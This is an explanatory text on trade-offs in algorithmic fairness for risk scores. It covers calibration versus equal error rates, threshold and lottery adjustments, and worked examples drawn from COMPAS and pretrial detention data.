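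A developer may also need group membership to calibrate a score. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones, and a model with race as an input could use the feature only for white defendants. Hellman argued in 2020 that American law is less of a barrier to using group membership this way than many developers assume. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, so a developer can't treat the argument as settled law.

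European discrimination law also covers effects, but it sets no fixed ratio. A neutral rule that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and policing. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest, so the start date may have changed.

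The Act does not specify a fairness test or a permitted gap, so a supplier has to choose a measure and defend it. Under strict safeguards, suppliers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. Checking calibration or error rates by ethnic group requires data on ethnicity.

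## Changing scores or thresholds to close a gap

A developer can close a gap without retraining the model by changing the scores or the thresholds. Each change gives up one kind of equality to get another, and most add mistakes. In the worked example, flagging everyone who scores 0.7 leads to 480 mistakes among 2,000 people, while the best rule with equal error rates in both groups leads to about 641. By contrast, adding one informative feature for group A could nearly equalize the false positive rates and cut the mistakes to 400.

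### Equal error rates without predictive parity

Hardt and colleagues adjust an existing score by setting a separate threshold for each group and, if necessary, deciding by lottery for people near the threshold. The method requires only people's scores and groups, plus past outcomes to estimate the error rates.

Each rule for a group is a point on a graph, with the false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical one. For group A, flagging nobody is the point (0, 0), flagging everyone who scores 0.7 is (0.36, 0.84), and flagging everyone is (1, 1). By flagging a random share of the people with a given score, the decision-maker can reach any point on the straight lines between these. B's lines pass through (0.086, 0.467) instead. Equal error rates put both groups at the same point, and the best one here is where their lines cross:

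- A, flagging some of the people who score 0.7: TPR = 2.33 × FPR;
- B, flagging everyone who scores 0.7 and some who score 0.2: TPR = 0.417 + 0.583 × FPR.

The lines cross at a false positive rate of 23.8% and a true positive rate of 55.6%. At that point, the rule flags a random 66% of the people in A who score 0.7. In B, it flags everyone who scores 0.7 and a random sixth of those who score 0.2.

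The number of harmless people flagged falls from 180 to about 119 in A and rises from 60 to about 167 in B. A flag also no longer indicates the same risk in both groups, because 70% of the flagged people in A have the outcome but only 50% of those in B. About 203 people in A with a 70% risk are not flagged, while 133 people in B with a 20% risk are.

Hardt and colleagues show that finding the best rule of this kind is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, the four unknowns are the chances of a flag for each combination of group and original prediction. The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example, if a missed case were more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule with equal error rates would be to flag everybody.

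Equal opportunity, a looser criterion that Hardt and colleagues also propose, requires only equal true positive rates. If the score takes many values, using a different threshold for each group achieves this without randomizing decisions.

Adjusting a score after training can work as well as training with a fairness constraint. Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting the best possible score gives the best possible rule with equal error rates. This guarantee doesn't hold for every imperfect score. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) cite constructed cases in which adjustment does worse than constrained training because the model class is too limited. They also cite a study of real data by Cruz and Hardt in which adjustment did better.

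Xian and Zhao's procedure handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds in the same way, even if the decision-maker has to estimate people's groups. It can't handle predictive parity, because that test compares people who received the same decision, and changing the decisions changes who those people are. Accuracy tends to fall faster as the permitted gap approaches zero. Xian and Zhao attribute this to both the unavoidable trade-off and errors in the original score, which reduce accuracy more under a strict limit.

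### Calibration with one equal error rate

A developer who wants to keep the score calibrated can equalize one kind of error but not both. Pleiss and colleagues measure errors from the scores, without a threshold. Their generalized false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, and their generalized false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people with it. They prove that a calibrated score can match two different combinations of these rates across groups only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

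One method makes the score less informative for the group with the lower error. Suppose better features moved group A's average scores to 0.27 for people without the outcome and 0.73 for people with it, while B's averages are still 0.243 and 0.433. To raise B's average for people without the outcome to 0.27, the developer picks 47.5% of B at random and gives them all a score of 0.3, B's base rate, regardless of their records. The score stays calibrated because 30% of a random sample of B have the outcome. But the average for people in B with the outcome falls to 0.37, so the gap between the groups among people with the outcome widens from 0.30 to 0.36.

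No other method would avoid this loss. If a score is calibrated in a group with a known base rate, the average score of the group's harmless people determines both the average score of everyone else in the group and the score's mean squared error. Every calibrated score that averages 0.27 for harmless people in B therefore has the same mean squared error as the lottery. A developer could only change how the loss is spread among B's members.

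With the original features, the method can't equalize average scores across A and B, either for people without the outcome or for people with it. People without the outcome average 0.38 in A, but a calibrated score can't raise their average in B above 0.3, which it reaches when everyone in B gets the base rate. People with the outcome average 0.433 in B, but their average in A can't fall below 0.5.

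The earlier formula gives the average score of harmless people in a group as the base rate times the share of the outcome's variance that the score leaves unexplained. B can match A only if this average in A is at most B's base rate of 0.3. Since A's base rate is 0.5, the score can leave at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the variance in A unexplained. It would have to explain at least 40%, but it explains only 24%, so B cannot match A.

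Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets:

- **Income.** They equalized the generalized false negative rate for women and men in the Adult data. The score stayed roughly calibrated, but the difference in false positives grew and so did the overall error.
- **Heart disease.** Among 906 adults, they equalized a weighted cost for middle-aged and older people, counting a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. The costs were almost equal to begin with, so the change was cheap. The two groups still faced different mixes of errors.
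- **COMPAS.** Equalizing the generalized false positive rate for black and white defendants was impossible. White defendants would have needed scores less informative than their base rate.

The condition predicts the COMPAS failure. The reoffending rate among white defendants is 77% of the rate among black defendants, so a calibrated score would have to explain at least 23% of the variance in reoffending among black defendants, but COMPAS's two labels explain under 8%.

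Pleiss and colleagues object that their own method achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and that it ignores information about people selected at random. They conclude that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

### Keeping two of three rates equal

For decisions, Chouldechova derives three options from the identity that links the positive predictive value (PPV) to the two error rates. A rule can equalize any two of these three quantities and let the third differ. Applied to the worked example, the options look like this, with the fewest possible mistakes in each case:

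| What the rule equalizes | PPV (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV only, with one threshold | 70% / 70% | 36% / 8.6% | 84% / 46.7% | 480 |
| PPV and false positive rate | 70% / 70% | 8.6% / 8.6% | 20% / 46.7% | 663 |
| PPV and false negative rate | 70% / 70% | 20% / 8.6% | 46.7% / 46.7% | 587 |
| Both error rates | 70% / 50% | 23.8% / 23.8% | 55.6% / 55.6% | 641 |

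Equal PPV and equal false positive rates would resolve the complaint about harmless people, but the rule would flag only 100 of the 500 people in A who have the outcome. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that this option would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%. Of the 1,901 black defendants who reoffended, the tool would miss about 1,290 instead of 532.

Chouldechova thinks the two options that preserve PPV are generally undesirable, because they may reduce the disparity among people who don't reoffend while increasing it among people who do, or the reverse. Equal error rates with unequal PPV may be preferable in some cases, and a decision-maker can bring error rates closer together by using a different cutoff for each group.

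All these options treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who respond to the consequences of a flag. It first equalizes error rates with a lottery like Hardt and colleagues', then removes the remaining conflict with predictive parity by adjusting those consequences. A heavier fine might deter more people and so lower a group's base rate. This approach depends on how strongly people respond. If the two groups need different consequences, it also replaces unequal error rates with unequal penalties for the same flag.

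### Equal selection rates and their cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what would be lost if a court applied each of several fairness requirements when deciding whom to detain before trial. They proved that, when risk estimates vary continuously, the best rule under each requirement sets a threshold for each group. For example, a rule might detain black defendants whose risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%.

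If selection rates must be equal, the court fixes the share to detain in each group and does best by detaining the riskiest people in that group. If false positive rates must be equal, suppose a rule detains some low-risk people and releases some high-risk people in the same group. Releasing one low-risk person lowers the expected number of harmless detainees by more than detaining one high-risk person raises it. The court can therefore replace some low-risk detainees with a slightly larger number of high-risk people without changing the false positive rate.

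The researchers then applied these rules to their Broward data, again detaining 30% of defendants, and compared the results with those from the single threshold. A "low-risk" detainee is someone the single threshold would have released.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
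| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person detained takes the place of a riskier person, who goes free.

In the worked example, a single threshold flags 800 people, of whom 560 have the outcome. If the decision-maker must divide the 800 flags equally between the groups, B gets 400, but only 200 of its members score 0.7. The other 200 flags go to people in B with a 20% risk, while 200 people in A with a 70% risk are no longer flagged. Only 460 of the people flagged then have the outcome, instead of 560.

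The Broward estimates may overstate how many crimes detention prevents, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted rearrests for violent crime within two years, and most defendants wait less time than that for trial. They also considered only immediate harms and benefits, not long-term effects on defendants and their communities. Because the outcome is arrest, differences in policing could also distort the comparison. The table is stronger evidence that the requirements involve a tradeoff than of its exact size.

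### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one threshold

As in the earlier example with base rates of 80% and 20%, a calibrated score can produce equal error rates at one threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, reconcile the two requirements by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates.

The lottery that equalized error rates in the worked example can be turned into such a score. The developer gives each person the outcome rate among people in the same group who received the same decision:

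| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of people the lottery flags | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The new score is calibrated by construction. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.4 flags the same people as the lottery, so both groups have the same error rates, 23.8% and 44.4%.

As in the earlier example, the theorems still hold, because the score fails both balance and predictive parity. People with the outcome have an average score of 0.55 in A and 0.37 in B. The separation gap in the scores has grown from 0.075 to 0.086 because the new score predicts less well. Reich and Vijaykumar relax the requirement that scores, and not only decisions, be balanced.

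The same calculation works for COMPAS, where Pleiss and colleagues' method failed. Using ProPublica's counts for the two labels, we remove the flag from a random 15% of flagged black defendants and flag a random 19% of the white defendants with a low label. The calibrated scores become 0.63 and 0.40 for black defendants and 0.51 and 0.29 for white defendants. At a threshold of 0.45, the false positive and false negative rates are both 38% for each race. Mistakes rise from 2,147 to about 2,361 among 6,150 people. Pleiss and colleagues could not match average scores, but matching the share of people above one threshold is easier.

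If a court with less room in its jail moved the threshold to 0.55, it would flag no white defendants, and the equality would no longer hold. The score also hides information. In the worked example, people in A with a 70% risk and people in A with a 20% risk both get a score of 0.37.

### Decisions that keep sufficiency

Sometimes a decision has to mean the same thing in each group, for example because an official sees only a "high risk" label. A single threshold doesn't ensure this, even if the score is calibrated. Benger and Ligett work out the best decisions that make the outcome rate equal across groups, both among people who are flagged and among people who aren't.

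Suppose a third group has 500 people who score 0.9 and 500 who score 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, 90% of its flagged members and 10% of its unflagged members have the outcome, compared with 70% and 20% in group A. No rule based on A's scores can separate people more sharply than that, so equalizing the rates requires making the third group's flags less accurate. The best rule for doing so flags a random 450 of its high scorers and a random 150 of its low scorers. Of these 600 people, 420 (70%) have the outcome, as do 80 (20%) of the 400 not flagged. Mistakes in the third group rise from 100 to 260, the same number as in A.

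Each group's scores determine which pairs of outcome rates a rule can reach. Benger and Ligett plot these pairs as a region for each group, then search the edge of the area where the regions overlap for the rule with the fewest mistakes or the one closest to separation. Both rules lie on that edge because, for a fixed total number of flags, a higher outcome rate among flagged people reduces mistakes and brings the groups' error rates closer together.

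They measure the distance from separation by comparing each group's flag rate among people with a given outcome to the flag rate among everyone with that outcome, then averaging the differences. In the original worked example, this average is 15 percentage points. Since the score has only two values, the single threshold already satisfies sufficiency. It also makes the fewest mistakes and comes as close to separation as any sufficient rule can, so the method can only confirm that narrowing the gap would require giving up sufficiency.

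Benger and Ligett's results on real data suggest that the price in accuracy is often small:

- **FICO credit scores.** The most accurate unconstrained rule was right 88.2% of the time. Among applicants it predicted would repay, 91% of white and 79% of black applicants did. The best sufficient rule brought both figures to 91%, with an accuracy of 86.8%. But among applicants it expected to default, 23% would have repaid, compared with 20% of white and 13% of black applicants before.
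- **Income of Californian men and women.** Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% on average over 100 divisions of the data. The outcome rates differed by less than half a percentage point between the sexes, among people flagged and among people not flagged.
- **COMPAS.** The best rule flagged black defendants with a score of 5 or more. For white defendants it was close to a cutoff of 6, with some random decisions. This example assumes that each score means the same risk for both races.

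The rule closest to separation often had similar accuracy. But with more groups, the regions overlap less and may not overlap at all.

### How much conflict remains when small gaps are acceptable

The theorems forbid exact equality, but most practitioners would accept small differences. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum, Drushchak and colleagues (2023) show that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible tests if the tests are relaxed slightly. They conclude that fairness on several measures for several groups at once is much more achievable than people had believed. According to Elzayn and Goldin, the paper also finds that better models make this more achievable.

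How much room there is depends mainly on the base rates. If both error rates are equal, Chouldechova's identity implies that the odds of the outcome among flagged people differ between the groups by the same factor as the base-rate odds. With base rates of 32% and 30%, that factor is 1.1, and the positive predictive values can differ by at most 2.3 percentage points, which few people would object to. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the factor is 2.33 and the difference can reach 21 points. It would then stay within a five-point tolerance only if at least 96% of the flagged people in the first group had the outcome. Bell and colleagues' result therefore helps when groups have similar base rates or the model is very accurate, but it helps little with a score like COMPAS.

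Chouldechova makes a similar point about COMPAS, that if PPV may differ even slightly between groups, a large set of error rates becomes possible for black defendants. Giving them the same error rates as white defendants would require a PPV of 70% for black defendants and 59% for white ones. This is mathematically possible, but the two COMPAS labels aren't accurate enough to achieve it. At the white false positive rate of 23.5%, they can identify at most 38% of black reoffenders, compared with 52% of white ones.

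Elzayn and Goldin describe another approach, a 2025 method by Meike Zehlike and colleagues. The user chooses how much priority to give calibration and balance, and the method moves the scores in that direction. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. The method makes the choice explicit, which is useful when a policymaker has to defend it, but the model's accuracy still limits how much the conflict can be reduced.

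### What happened when researchers applied fairness methods

Elzayn and Goldin tested methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two open-source toolkits. Some reweight the training data, some add a fairness constraint to training, and others change the predictions afterwards. On the four datasets they had used to check the accounting identity, methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased the sum of miscalibration and imbalance.

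The same happens with the equal-error-rate rule in the worked example. The lottery reduces weighted imbalance from 0.0375 to zero but raises weighted miscalibration from zero to 0.045, because the decisions carry less information.

Elzayn and Goldin also trained logistic regressions with a penalty on imbalance. As they increased the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew and accuracy worsened. When they penalised only the imbalance among people with the outcome, the imbalance among people without it also fell in some datasets. In the COMPAS data, the imbalance among people without the outcome moved the opposite way, far enough to change sign.

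The accounting identity ties the sum to accuracy, so part of this result was certain in advance. The experiments also show that common methods lose accuracy in practice. The methods may still be useful, because the sum weights miscalibration and imbalance equally, and someone with good reason to care more about error rates may accept the tradeoff.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's tool for group-specific thresholds to eight tasks, including loan default, bar exam results and medical visits. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates for 9 of the 14 models where the groups' rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it for 3 of the 4 models where they differed by less than 5 points.

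Both figures should be read with caution. Four of the five failures at large gaps came from very small groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the tool narrowed the gap in all four cases. The fifth failure was a random forest that had almost memorised its training records. Narla had chosen the thresholds on those same records, and choosing them on separate data reduced the gap from 0.235 to 0.007. Five of the 14 models also used the same law school data. The evidence that the tool widens small gaps is even weaker, because one of the three increases was only from 0.018 to 0.019 and the other two came from a single dataset of farm loans.

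The loan default results are a clearer warning. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The adjustment brought this ratio to 0.97, but the ratio alone doesn't show that the tool got there by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. Part of this rise occurred because the tool weighted errors among defaulters and non-defaulters equally, which the original model didn't do.

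### Better information about the worse-served group

New information can narrow a gap and reduce mistakes together, which no adjustment to an already optimal rule can do. Suppose a new feature divides the 600 people in group A who score 0.7 into 400 with a 90% risk and 200 with a 30% risk. The base rate is unchanged, and so is group B. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone:

| | Original features | New feature for A | Equal error rates by lottery |
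|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (A / B) | 36% / 8.6% | 8% / 8.6% | 23.8% / 23.8% |
| True positive rate (A / B) | 84% / 46.7% | 72% / 46.7% | 55.6% / 55.6% |
| PPV (A / B) | 70% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 70% / 50% |
| Mistakes | 480 | 400 | 641 |

The new feature reduces the number of harmless people flagged in A from 180 to 40 and changes nothing for B. It also brings the true positive rates closer together. PPV is now unequal, consistent with the theorems, but this is because flags in A have become more reliable.

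Which group needs the investment depends on the complaint. Better features for A help harmless people in A who are now flagged. If a flag brings treatment and the concern is people in B whom the score misses, the developer should look for features that identify them. For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues recommend more data or better features for black defendants, because neither calibrated scores with unequal error rates nor miscalibrated scores with equal error rates seemed satisfactory to them. Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates encourages such investment, because poor prediction for one group then hurts the decision-maker, who can reduce the harm by predicting better.

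*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes collecting more information during the decision process for the groups or individuals who need it. For example, a lender could ask an applicant with a short credit history for rent receipts instead of drawing lots among applicants with the same score. In the paper's experiments, such methods equalized error rates better than lotteries did.

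A developer can find out whether a group needs more records or new features by training the model on increasing numbers of that group's records. If predictions for the group are still improving when all the records have been used, collecting more should help. If the improvement has stopped, even a flexible model will need new features. Some useful features may be too intrusive or too expensive to collect.

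If a decision can't wait for better information, changing the thresholds is usually safer than changing the calibrated score. Anyone reviewing a case can still see both the estimated risk and the adjustment, and the decision-maker can withdraw the adjustment once the model improves.
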